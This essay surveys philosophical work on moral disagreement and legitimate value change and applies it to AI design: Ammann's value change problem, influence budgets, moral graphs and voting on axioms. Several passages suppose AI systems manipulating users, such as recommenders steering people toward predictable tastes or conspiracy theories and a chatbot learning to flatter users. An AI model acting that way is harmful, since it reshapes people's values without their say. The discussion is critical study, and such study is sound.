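The simplest explanation is that people have different confidence in the premises. For example, one proof derives the Repugnant Conclusion from the Mere Addition Principle and the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. If we grant the proof's other assumptions, the two principles and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, so a consistent person's probabilities for these three claims can add up to at most 200 per cent. Someone like Huemer might give the two principles 95 per cent each and the denial 10 per cent, while someone else might give the Mere Addition Principle 10 per cent and the other two claims 95 per cent each. Both are consistent, so checking the proof again will not change either person's mind. They would have to discuss why they trust their premises, as Huemer does when he argues that people can't imagine large numbers.

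People who have identified the premise they dispute may still end up disagreeing about a different one. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the argument between Allais and Savage could be about axioms other than the sure-thing principle, such as transitivity or the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. Someone who is unsure about the sure-thing principle may have firmer views about these axioms, but Allais and Savage's successors could disagree about them too.

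People may also read the same symbols differently. Two economists who accept the Pareto principle can mean different things by "better off". *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) proposes banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. Suppose the convert's siblings can no longer use the word "improvement". The sister says that the convert is calmer and keeps her promises, and the brother says that she has stopped thinking for herself. If each accepts what the other says, but they still disagree about whether to encourage a cousin to follow the convert, their dispute was partly verbal and partly substantive.

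Perhaps neither life is better because the goods they contain are incomparable. Joseph Raz described a mark of incomparability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career would be better for her. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better career. If the higher salary would not make law better, the careers are not equally good either. Ruth Chang holds that such options can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome thinks it is merely vague which is better, as it can be vague whether someone is bald.

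Incomparability would explain why careful people fail to agree about the convert. But if the two lives are incomparable, the sister and the brother are both wrong, since each ranks one life above the other, and we would need to explain why they are so sure. Incomparability also doesn't explain disputes in which one side thinks the answer is obvious, such as whether the conspiracy theorist has improved.

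Bias and self-interest can explain that confidence. The congregation gained a member through her conversion and her family lost a companion, so both have a stake in whether it counts as an improvement. Aumann reports Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already believe. Cowen and Hanson argue that most people who knowingly disagree are not being honest with themselves, because each overrates his own judgement. Scholars also have theories to defend. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) discusses the claim that it is hard to argue someone out of a fully worked-out ethical position using considerations they would accept.

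It is easy to accuse an opponent of bias, but the accusation needs evidence beyond his disagreement. Bias explains family quarrels better than it does the division over Newcomb's problem, where hardly anybody stands to gain. Different confidence in the premises seems enough to explain that division and much of the disagreement in population ethics. Freivogel's agents suggest how such differences can last even when everyone reasons well. All four explanations probably play some part in the convert's case.

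### Is anyone mistaken?

Philosophers who agree about these causes still disagree about what the remaining disagreement means. Moral realists think that if one person says the convert's life improved and another says it didn't, at least one of them is mistaken, though both may have reasoned well. Similarly, mathematicians once disagreed about conjectures that somebody later proved, and there was a right answer all along.

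J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral disagreement is different, because people's ways of life explain it better than the idea that some of them perceive objective values poorly. This explanation fits the siblings if the sister has also joined the congregation. A realist can reply that the argument would apply to philosophy too. Philosophers are about as divided over moral realism as over many moral questions, so if lasting disagreement showed there was no fact of the matter, there would be no fact about whether moral realism was true.

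Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention Michael Smith, a realist who seems to hold that moral realism is true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. Their simulation gives some reason to doubt that the method alone would produce this convergence. But it is weak evidence against Smith, because he was thinking of inquirers with full information and every relevant argument, while the simulated agents work alone with a handful of strategies.

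Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval or a plan about how to live, instead of describing facts. In the 1940s, Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If one friend wants to eat at a restaurant with music and the other wants somewhere quiet, they disagree about what to do, although neither believes anything false. An expressivist can say the same about the siblings, and expects disagreement to continue after people accept the same proofs, because they can have different attitudes to the axioms. An expressivist may still call the brother wrong, but that judgement also expresses an attitude.

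Expressivists have more trouble explaining how there can be moral proofs. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that someone can say "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without condemning lying. Proofs are full of conditionals like this, and it isn't obvious what attitude they express. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have proposed that a moral argument is valid when anyone who accepts its premises but rejects its conclusion has attitudes or plans that clash. If this works, we can learn from a theorem in ethics which combinations of attitudes are incoherent, but we still have to choose among the others.

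According to relativists, moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture. The convert may then be better off by the congregation's standard and worse off by her family's, and both sides can be right. But then it's hard to see what they disagree about, even though neither side thinks it is only reporting its own standard.

Constructivists hold that there are truths about what we should do, but they depend on what follows from the point of view of someone who has to make choices. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that everyone who acts is committed to some of the same moral principles. If she is right, disagreement about these principles always involves a mistake in reasoning that a proof could in principle reveal. Sharon Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. On her view, a proof that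 something follows from the convert's own values can establish what the convert has reason to do, but may not establish what the convert's brother has reason to do.

Freivogel's results matter more to Street's view than to the others. If correct reasoning from different starting points often leads to incompatible conclusions, then on her view different people will often have reasons to value incompatible things. Freivogel himself concludes only that people can be justified in holding incompatible views. A realist can accept that, since someone can be justified in believing something false.

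In the 2020 survey, about 59 per cent of the philosophers favoured some form of realism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism, and 5 per cent the error theory, Mackie's view that moral claims are about objective values and are false because there are none. The choice between these views can affect how the siblings should respond to each other. If the sister is a realist and thinks her brother is as careful and well informed as she is, his disagreement gives her a reason to be less confident, just as it would if they had added up a restaurant bill and got different totals. If she thinks they merely started with different values, his disagreement gives her much less reason to doubt her own, though she may still have to compromise with him about what to tell the cousin.

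## Can rules about how values change replace agreement on where they should go?

The convert's sister and brother may never agree about whether their cousin should join her congregation. They could still agree that nobody may lie to him, exhaust him or keep him from his friends to get him to join. If enough people accepted rules like these, they might not need to agree about which values are best.

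### Ammann's value change problem

The researcher Nora Ammann defends this approach in her sequence of posts *The Value Change Problem* (2023). She argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that designers should avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

Some of Ammann's readers doubted that values are malleable in the sense that matters. One commenter held that our deepest values should never change, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in how we serve them. A man who comes to love poetry, for example, may simply have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that we can always invent some deeper, fixed value to explain a change, so such explanations rule nothing out. She adds that people keep meeting situations they had never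 imagined, and that it is hard to believe they had a hidden attitude to each one all along. A child's hatred of violence, for example, fits with her growing up to be a pacifist, but also with her coming to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace.

To show that some changes are legitimate and others are not, Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing one video about it after another, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

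All three end up with the same taste, so people who object only to Elsa's case must be objecting to how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts whenever he liked, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and video platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point and concludes that it doesn't tell us everything about legitimacy.

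In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann explains how a firm might cause illegitimate change without meaning any harm. A recommender that has to predict what people will watch can either learn more about them or steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict. An assistant that orders someone's meals might do better if that person came to want a burger and fries every time. A commenter who had studied such systems objected that they do not always gain by making people predictable, since clickbait may attract clicks but make readers less predictable later. The commenter also thought that Ammann put too much emphasis on firms' motives, because even a completely benevolent firm would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that. Ammann largely agreed.

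Preventing legitimate change also does harm, in her view, because people have a claim to shape their own lives and because we have often been wrong about what is valuable and may be wrong again. She draws on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. Suppose a school cares about curiosity and wisdom but starts to measure its pupils by their average grades. Teachers and pupils pay more attention to grades and gradually get worse at noticing the curiosity that grades leave out. A program that selected applicants by grades would ignore curiosity more consistently than any human reader, who might come across an unusual applicant and reconsider what the school was looking for.

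Another commenter went through several criteria of legitimacy and found a problem with each. The first rules out changes caused by physically rearranging the brain, as when an iron rod through the skull alters a man's personality, but antidepressants also act on the brain, and many patients are glad of the result. The second requires that the person take the treatment voluntarily, but a patient could voluntarily take a drug that, against all expectation, gives her schizophrenia. The third requires that she also approve of the change in advance. The commenter's counterexample is Gandhi being offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, where each pill makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He might approve of the first pill, which would make him readier to take the second, and so on.

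Gandhi's case is also awkward for Ammann, because he chooses every pill himself and can stop at any time. Other changes seem acceptable even though nobody could stop them halfway. One reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stand still. Ammann found this example somewhat compelling, but she accepts that her criterion would forbid some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everybody against war, unless the button somehow preserved each person's say in the matter. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

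### Looking back and looking ahead

Ammann asks whether people could steer a change while it was happening. The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks how they would react if they looked back on it. On his account, autonomy requires that a person can make competent decisions and that the values behind them are her own. A value is her own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. To be alienated from it, she must want to reject it and resist its effects, not just have mixed feelings about it.

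Christman imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow the cause on finding this out, she is not autonomous with respect to it. Christman's earlier test, from 1991 and quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), was whether a person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The two tests can give different results for a woman who thinks her parents were too strict but likes the person she became. She might fail the 1991 test, because she might have resisted her upbringing if she had seen what it was doing to her, but she passes the later one because she accepts her character knowing where it came from.

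A value can pass Christman's test even if the change that produced it was illegitimate. If the revolutionary remembered the torture and embraced the cause anyway, the cause would be her own, but her kidnappers would still have wronged her.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who try to acquire values they do not yet have. Someone might take up fine food or try to become braver, with only a dim sense of what is good about it. Callard calls their reasons "proleptic" because these people act in anticipation of a value they cannot yet fully appreciate. Daniel had such reasons for going to concerts. Paul argued that people often can't evaluate a new kind of life before living it. Callard answers that they can approach it gradually and rationally, learning what is good about it as they go. But a dim sense that something is valuable can be mistaken. The conspiracy theorist may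 have kept watching because he sensed that the videos were leading him to an important truth.

The three accounts agree about a depressed woman who chooses to take medication and finds that she cares about her friends again. She can stop taking it, she would not disavow her affection on learning that the pills restored it, and she was working towards a life whose appeal she could barely feel at the time. The accounts are harder to apply to small children. A six-year-old cannot redirect her own schooling, and she may have no idea what values her teachers hope she will acquire. Christman can at least ask how she would look back on her schooling as an adult, though he adds that her approval doesn't count if it severely limited her chances to raise questions.

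These accounts differ on advertising. If a campaign gives people a taste for a brand of coffee without their active participation, Ammann's criterion counts against the change. But most of them probably wouldn't mind learning where the taste came from, so it would pass Christman's test. Similarly, almost all of the seriously ill patients kept their answers after learning that a ticked box had influenced their choice of care. People who pick up a taste from an advertisement are not aspiring in Callard's sense, but she describes one good way to acquire values and need not condemn all the others.

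Christman's test also depends on people's ability to understand themselves. He discusses Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, in which Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. Whenever Jude reflects on his feelings, his Christian upbringing leads him to explain them as friendship. He feels alienated from his love and not from his upbringing, although the love seems more truly his. Psychoanalysts think many of our motives are hidden from us in this way. If they are right, some people may need therapy before their reflection shows which values are their own.

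Indoctrination seems the easiest case, since Elsa fails all three tests. But a member of another cult might learn exactly how its leaders isolated and exhausted her and still not disavow her faith, saying that God used them to reach her. To deny that the faith is her own, Christman has to show that something is wrong with how she reflects on it.

### A budget for influence

Engineers can't program a computer to respect self-determination without saying what to measure. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them, and they write several of these limits as formulas. Their limit on influence compares two paths. One is how a person's preferences would develop with the system, and the other is a reference path, such as how they would develop without it. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between her expected preferences on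 the two paths at step *t*. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* for every step *t*

Here *T* is the last step, *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ* is the limit for each step.

Suppose a program teaches algebra to a boy whose interest in it is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The budget is 5 and the weekly limit is 2. The reference path could be what would happen if nobody taught him, or if a human tutor did.

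| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest with the program | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Interest with no tutor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Interest with a human tutor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Program's distance from no tutor | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Program's distance from human tutor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The program breaks both limits when compared with no tutor, with a total distance of 13 and a largest distance of 5, but satisfies both when compared with a human tutor. By that second comparison, a program that left the boy alone would break both limits, because his interest would be lower than with a human tutor, by 10 in total and by 4 in the last week.

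Kanwal and Tran say that the right reference path depends on the context, and suggest a human tutor as a possible standard in education. But people who disagree about an influence will also disagree about what to compare it with. If the congregation built an app to win converts, it might propose a human missionary as the standard, and the app could then convert people as effectively as missionaries do. The cousin's family would want to compare the app with having neither an app nor a missionary. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that comparing a system with no intervention is not enough when someone's present path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. To recognise such a path, we have to judge where it leads, which rules about process were supposed to make unnecessary.

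The formulas measure the size of a change but not its direction, so boring the boy uses up the budget just as inspiring him does. If the standard is having no tutor, a program that lowered his interest from 2 to 1 in the first week and kept it there would pass, with a total of 4. A change also counts against the budget at every step it lasts, so a craze that soon faded would use less of it than a modest, lasting love of algebra. With a budget of 5, the program could raise the boy's interest by 1 for five weeks, but if the rule covered a year, it could raise it by less than 0.1 for the full year.

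Kanwal and Tran intend the limit for each step to control how fast people change, but as written, it controls how far they are from the reference path at any moment. A program that raised the boy's interest by only 0.1 a week would eventually exceed the limit, while one that took him from 2 points above the path to 2 points below it in a single week would not. The formula also compares averages, so a recommender that was equally likely to make someone 5 points more left-wing or 5 points more right-wing would use none of its budget, because her expected position would not move. Designers could fix these two faults by limiting how far a person's preferences may move from one step to the next, and by comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages. Repairs like these would not determine which reference path to use.

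Two of the other limits do little to stop indoctrination. One caps the total conflict over time among a person's wants, goals and deeper values, and the other caps her dissatisfaction when she looks back from the end. A thoroughly indoctrinated person may feel no conflict and regret nothing. Another limit requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow. This would stop the congregation's app from inventing miracles, but Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from this limit, so the app could still teach that obedience matters more than a career.

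### The regress of meta-preferences

The cult member who thanks God for her isolation illustrates a general problem with asking people what they think of their own values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is truly someone's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her. The smoker's craving fails this test because she wishes she did not have it. But a cult can teach its members both to love God and to want to love God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress: if manipulation can also produce a meta-preference, we seem to need a further preference that approves of it, and then another that approves of that one.

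One of Ammann's commenters thought people have some fixed values about how their other values should change. That would end the regress, but if a cult had supplied the fixed values, they would only lock its members in. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that autonomy requires authentic values, which must have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This also ends the regress, because it doesn't matter what the person thinks of her values. Taken strictly, though, the requirement may exclude everyone, since all parents use some coercion on their children.

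Christman's reply is more moderate. He requires that a person's reflection not result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular verdict. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps her from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her chances to ask questions. He requires only that these factors be absent, not that a further preference approve of her reflection. This seems to work for the cult member. If her leaders could have made her equally grateful for the opposite doctrine, we learn little about her doctrine from her gratitude. But someone has to decide which factors count as distorting. Hardly anyone would defend torture, but many religious parents would deny that a sheltered schooling distorts their children's judgement.

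Kanwal and Tran call their limits "meta-preferences" too, although designers impose them on the system and the user need not hold them. The system therefore can't loosen the limits by changing the user's mind. The designers' own values also came from somewhere, so the regress may continue with them. But a rule can be good even if its author's values have a doubtful history, and other people can examine the arguments for it. They may still reject those arguments because of what they value.

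### Do process rules favour one way of life?

Suppose a woman, after careful thought and under no pressure, joins a religious order in which a superior will make most of her decisions. Some philosophers hold that she is no longer autonomous, because autonomy requires independence from other people's commands as well as a free initial choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the concept would then cover only ways of life that a particular theory approves of. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes a stronger view, on which a person may lack autonomy if her values are morally flawed or clearly bad for her. Building either view into a rule about how values change would bring back the dispute about which lives are good.

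Ammann and Christman try to avoid this by saying nothing about which values a person may end up with. Critics still object that rules like theirs favour people who question themselves and are ready to change. Christman discusses a woman who tells her husband at breakfast that she has been reconsidering their marriage. Even if she has decided to stay, he may be hurt, and something between them may be lost. Some commitments are valuable partly because people do not keep reviewing them. A religious community may think the same about faith, and regard a rule that members must always be able to reconsider as an attack on its way of life.

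Christman's test is less demanding than this objection suggests. It depends on how people would react if they reflected, so they need not actually examine their marriages. They can reflect on one trait at a time, and they pass if they do not reject what they find, even if they have regrets. The nun passes as long as learning how she came to her vocation would not make her disavow it. Ammann's criterion is harder for her to meet, because a lifelong vow is meant to prevent her from changing course. Ammann could say that the nun only had to be free while she was acquiring her values, but a vow taken early may also shape the values she acquires later.

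Process rules are therefore not neutral, but they may not have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Freyenhagen argues that the idea of autonomy can include a modest set of values if reasonable people with different views of life could all accept them. A ban on torture, secret drugging and lies would probably meet this test. A right to hear the other side and a right to leave are harder to justify this way because some communities would reject them, and calling those communities unreasonable would only shift the disagreement to what counts as reasonable.

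The convert's sister and brother might accept even these rights for their cousin and still disagree about how to apply them. If the congregation invites the cousin to a month's retreat without telephones, the sister may think it would let him think in peace, while the brother may worry that it would isolate him. They could settle on a week with visits without agreeing on whether obedience matters more than a career, though the brother will probably push for a shorter stay because he thinks it doesn't.

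## What may designers decide, and on whose authority?

Even if a company has studied every argument about value change and found none conclusive, its video recommender still has to put some video at the top of the screen. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers a system that keeps a list of options, none of which beats another on every value, instead of ranking them all on one scale. The list represents the disagreement accurately, but the system must choose one option from it whenever it acts. Its designers can weight the values, let the system choose at random, or have it ask a person each time, which is impractical with millions of users.

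Spizzirri concludes that these methods only postpone the weighing of values, but that is too strong a claim about random choice. A woman who can't rank a career in law against one as a clarinetist may toss a coin without claiming that either is better. But a company that tosses a coin for millions of people has still decided what happens to them, and they can ask what entitled it to decide.

### Choices that take a side

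Some design choices only implement an aim that everyone concerned shares. Suppose a university's teachers and students all want a program that teaches students to recognise a fugue. The designers test two sets of exercises to see which one teaches more students to do this. A student who loves thrillers and a professor who loves late Beethoven can both accept the result, because they disagree about the worth of the music, not about which exercises work.

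With other choices, designers take a side in the dispute. Bob's assistant leaves him alone if it adds up his ratings over two steps, but not if it adds them up over three. An engineer might set this number without consulting anyone, yet the shorter horizon protects the values Bob has now and the longer one favours those he would acquire. Designers also take a side when they choose the reference path for an influence budget or the fairness measure for a risk score.

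A design choice takes a side if people who agreed about all its effects would still want different settings. Many choices that look technical take sides in this way. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the stages of building an AI system and find something at every stage that outsiders may care about. Whoever labels the training data, for example, may have to decide whether a filmed sermon counts as education or propaganda. Even the choice of model architecture can affect how easily people find out why the system recommended something.

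Spizzirri thinks that assuming people have a utility function is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. Whether it is one depends on how designers use the function. They can use it only to predict which video someone will click without taking a view about the good life. But if they maximise it, they treat every pair of lives as comparable, and anyone who thinks the convert's two lives are incomparable has reason to object.

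### Who should choose?

One view is that designers should choose openly and answer for their choices. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) want developers to align AI systems with transparent axioms rather than observed human behaviour. They think people are reasonably good at stating rational principles and rather bad at acting on them. Behaviour is also poor evidence when the sample is unrepresentative, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. If the congregation trained an app on how its members respond to sermons, the data would exclude people who had left, however many members it covered.

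People can at least inspect an axiom such as "never hide from users that other people disagree". But publishing an axiom doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. The convert's brother could read and understand the congregation's axioms and still object to them.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if designers found that theory, they could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose it on everyone who disagreed.

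Sometimes people already support the same principle for different reasons, which John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks they promote welfare. But the most widely supported rights are rights against being harmed, which give little guidance about what a recommender should show. People who support the same principle can also disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but interpretations of those principles differed substantially.

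Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, and perhaps subject to human control. They would presumably also reject secret manipulation, since any of them might be its victim. It is harder to say what they would decide about the convert. If her sister and brother forgot their own beliefs, they would have no basis for comparing the career she lost with the faith she found. They might leave such matters to each individual, but the congregation could object that this already favours the brother.

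If there is no existing consensus and no obvious hypothetical one, designers could let the people affected choose. Gabriel notes that a vote can make principles binding in a way that a good argument for them does not. Bachmann and colleagues would give those affected a say at every stage of development, with more weight for some groups at some stages, and would set these weights democratically too. But when a system changes its users, it is unclear who should get a vote. Bob's family is affected, and so is the conspiracy theorist Bob might become, who cannot vote before the change and would vote for the system after it.

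Where no option is acceptable to everybody, perhaps nobody should build the system. Amsterdam's advisory council took this position about scoring welfare applicants, and Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to build a system as the first question people should decide together. The case for not building is strong when a system could seriously harm people who never agreed to it. But as a general rule, it gives every objector a veto, much like the ParetoUD objective that left Diana on her couch. People who want an artificial trainer would have to do without one because others dislike the idea.

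A company could avoid much of this conflict by offering the trainer only to people who ask for it and letting them choose the settings. It would still need a default for users who express no view. The study of seriously ill patients suggests that many of these users would keep the company's default.

### Leaving room for later changes

Designers who doubt their own choices can try to make them easy to revise. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that people who study how to build values into technology had paid little attention to how those values may change once the technology is in use. He classified such changes and proposed several technical features for coping with them. A new value may emerge, for example, or people may come to understand an old one differently. In this literature, "value change" can also include learning a new fact, such as that a product damages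 health.

Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, recommend adaptability, flexibility in use and robustness. A recommender system is adaptable if the company can replace its scoring rule without rebuilding everything else. It is flexible if users can put it to different uses as it stands, for example by turning off personal recommendations. It is robust if it would still serve people tolerably well after their values shifted.

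Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend these strategies particularly for value change with an external cause. If drivers come to care more about pollution, a route planner should adapt to that. But if a recommender has made Bob love conspiracy theories, adapting to his new values would complete the damage. Designers therefore need to know what caused a change before they adapt to it, and Bob and his family may disagree about the cause.

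A company may be able to restore an earlier version of its software in an afternoon, but that doesn't undo how the newer version has changed its users. This is a reason to try a risky design on a few informed volunteers first. Adaptability also has a drawback, because it gives power to whoever controls later changes. A new owner could use an easily adapted recommender to spread propaganda, so some protections should be hard to remove.

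### Asking 500 Americans

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tests a way for the public to choose the values that guide a chatbot. In an earlier project, people voted online on proposed principles, and the popular ones included "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can support that principle because it leaves open what the right thing is.

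The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what a good answer should take into account. If the participant replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One criterion participants came up with was whether the answer would help the girl find people with more life experience. By the end, 97 per cent of participants had a card.

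In the next stage, which was about value change itself, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one card's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may capture what was really important about the second, for instance, or balance it against something else that matters. Where a majority agreed that a move was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

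The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that follows chains of links. Suppose 30 people judge value A wiser than B, and 10 people judge D wiser than A. If we count votes, A beats D by 30 to 10. PageRank puts D first, because support for A also counts towards D. The researchers hoped that this would give weight to uncommon experience, and in one case it did. As more people took part, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered having an abortion, rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by votes.

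Half the participants finished within about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Three-quarters gained respect for the other participants. The researchers left about 4 per cent of conflicts unresolved and omitted them from the graph.

Those figures are remarkable for such divisive questions, but they are weaker evidence of moral agreement than they seem. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving of the storytelling. Asking another group about the same two values with the story reversed would help show how much this mattered. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. Participants were also deciding how a chatbot should talk to the girl, which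 is easier to agree on than abortion. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a right may both want her to talk to an older person she trusts, which gives the designer a usable rule for the chatbot but doesn't resolve their disagreement about abortion.

PageRank also assumes that if D is wiser than A, and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. The researchers found that this seemed to hold for at least one step and wanted more research. The example of Gandhi's pills suggests that longer chains are riskier, because each step can look acceptable even when the end result does not.

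The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. If they had told 500 members of the congregation about a woman who came to care more about obeying God than about her career, most would probably have said she had become wiser. Her former colleagues might well have said the opposite. A representative sample of Americans has some claim to decide how a chatbot should speak to Americans, but less claim to decide how it should speak to everyone else.

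In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this approach from chatbots to the institutions around them. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. To address this, they propose "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. Values cards are an early example. They hope such models will help distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

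Thick models are supposed to separate values that most people recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. This distinction could help with someone who scrolls compulsively and hates it. It would help less with the student, because football and Beethoven both look like tastes, or with a cult member who endorses her new faith on reflection. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which constrains language without determining what people say. But speakers of a language mostly agree about its grammar, while people who disagree about value change may also disagree about what counts as a value.

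### Voting on the axioms

A designer could ask people which axioms the system's decisions should obey, instead of asking which values are wise. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) defines a decision as a situation, a rule and the outcome the rule gives in that situation. It defines an axiom as any condition that each decision either obeys or violates. An axiom can therefore express the view of someone who cares only about outcomes, or of someone who insists on a particular rule.

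Others had already proposed ways to decide with axioms. In Marie Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss's procedure, a group lists its axioms in order and adopts the outcome required by the first axiom that allows only one in the case at hand. In Franz Dietrich's 2005 proposal, each member names a rule, and the group adopts the outcome that most of these rules give.

Abramowitz and Mattei show how such procedures can mislead people. In a concrete version of their abstract example, three people are deciding whether an artificial trainer should suggest exercise. Ann cares only about what the trainer does, and wants it to suggest exercise when the user is rested and stay silent when the user is tired. Ben insists on the rule "always suggest", and Cara on the rule "never suggest". The table lists who would accept the trainer's decision in each situation.

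| Rule the trainer follows | User is rested | User is tired |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggest | Ann and Ben | Ben |
| Never suggest | Cara | Ann and Cara |
| Suggest only when rested | Ann | Ann |

No single rule gets the most support in both situations. The designers might therefore apply Ben's rule when the user is rested and Cara's when she is tired, so that two people out of three seem to accept every decision. But this trainer would be following the rule in the last row, which Ben and Cara both reject. If the designers told Ben that the trainer had followed his rule today, they would deceive him, because the trainer would have stayed silent if the user had been tired. Abramowitz and Mattei call this "counterfactual deception". Designers who give each person the explanation that person wants to hear are especially prone to it.

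Voting on axioms also turns part of the dispute into one about how to run the vote. Someone has to decide who votes, how to order the axioms and whether a majority is enough. Spizzirri argues that preferences about how to resolve value conflicts are themselves values, so people will disagree about those too, until somebody ends the regress with an arbitrary choice. Gabriel also sees a risk of regress when people vote on principles.

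Going up a level can still help, because people who disagree about a case may agree about a procedure, as the convert's sister and brother might about their cousin. A group can stop at the first level where enough of its members accept the procedure, without proving that the procedure is correct. However, this works only if people don't choose axioms to get the results they want. If the brother sees that an axiom would keep his cousin out of the congregation, he may vote for it for that reason, and the siblings will have the same quarrel in more abstract language. Rawls's veil of ignorance would prevent this by keeping voters from knowing who they are, but real voters do know.

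### What companies tell their models

In practice, AI companies make most of these choices themselves. OpenAI publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, its models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and give critical feedback when appropriate. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, Anthropic considers this a sign that something has gone wrong.

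Like those of Ammann and Christman, these rules are about how values change, and they have similar gaps. A chatbot that learned to flatter users because they rated flattery highly would have no agenda, but it could still change what they care about. Disclosure is a useful test for tricks that work only in secret, but it would not have helped the patients who kept their answers after learning about the ticked box. If the convert asks a chatbot whether to stay in her congregation, a balanced list of reasons may seem neutral to her brother, while her sister may think that treating obedience to God as one consideration among many already takes his side.

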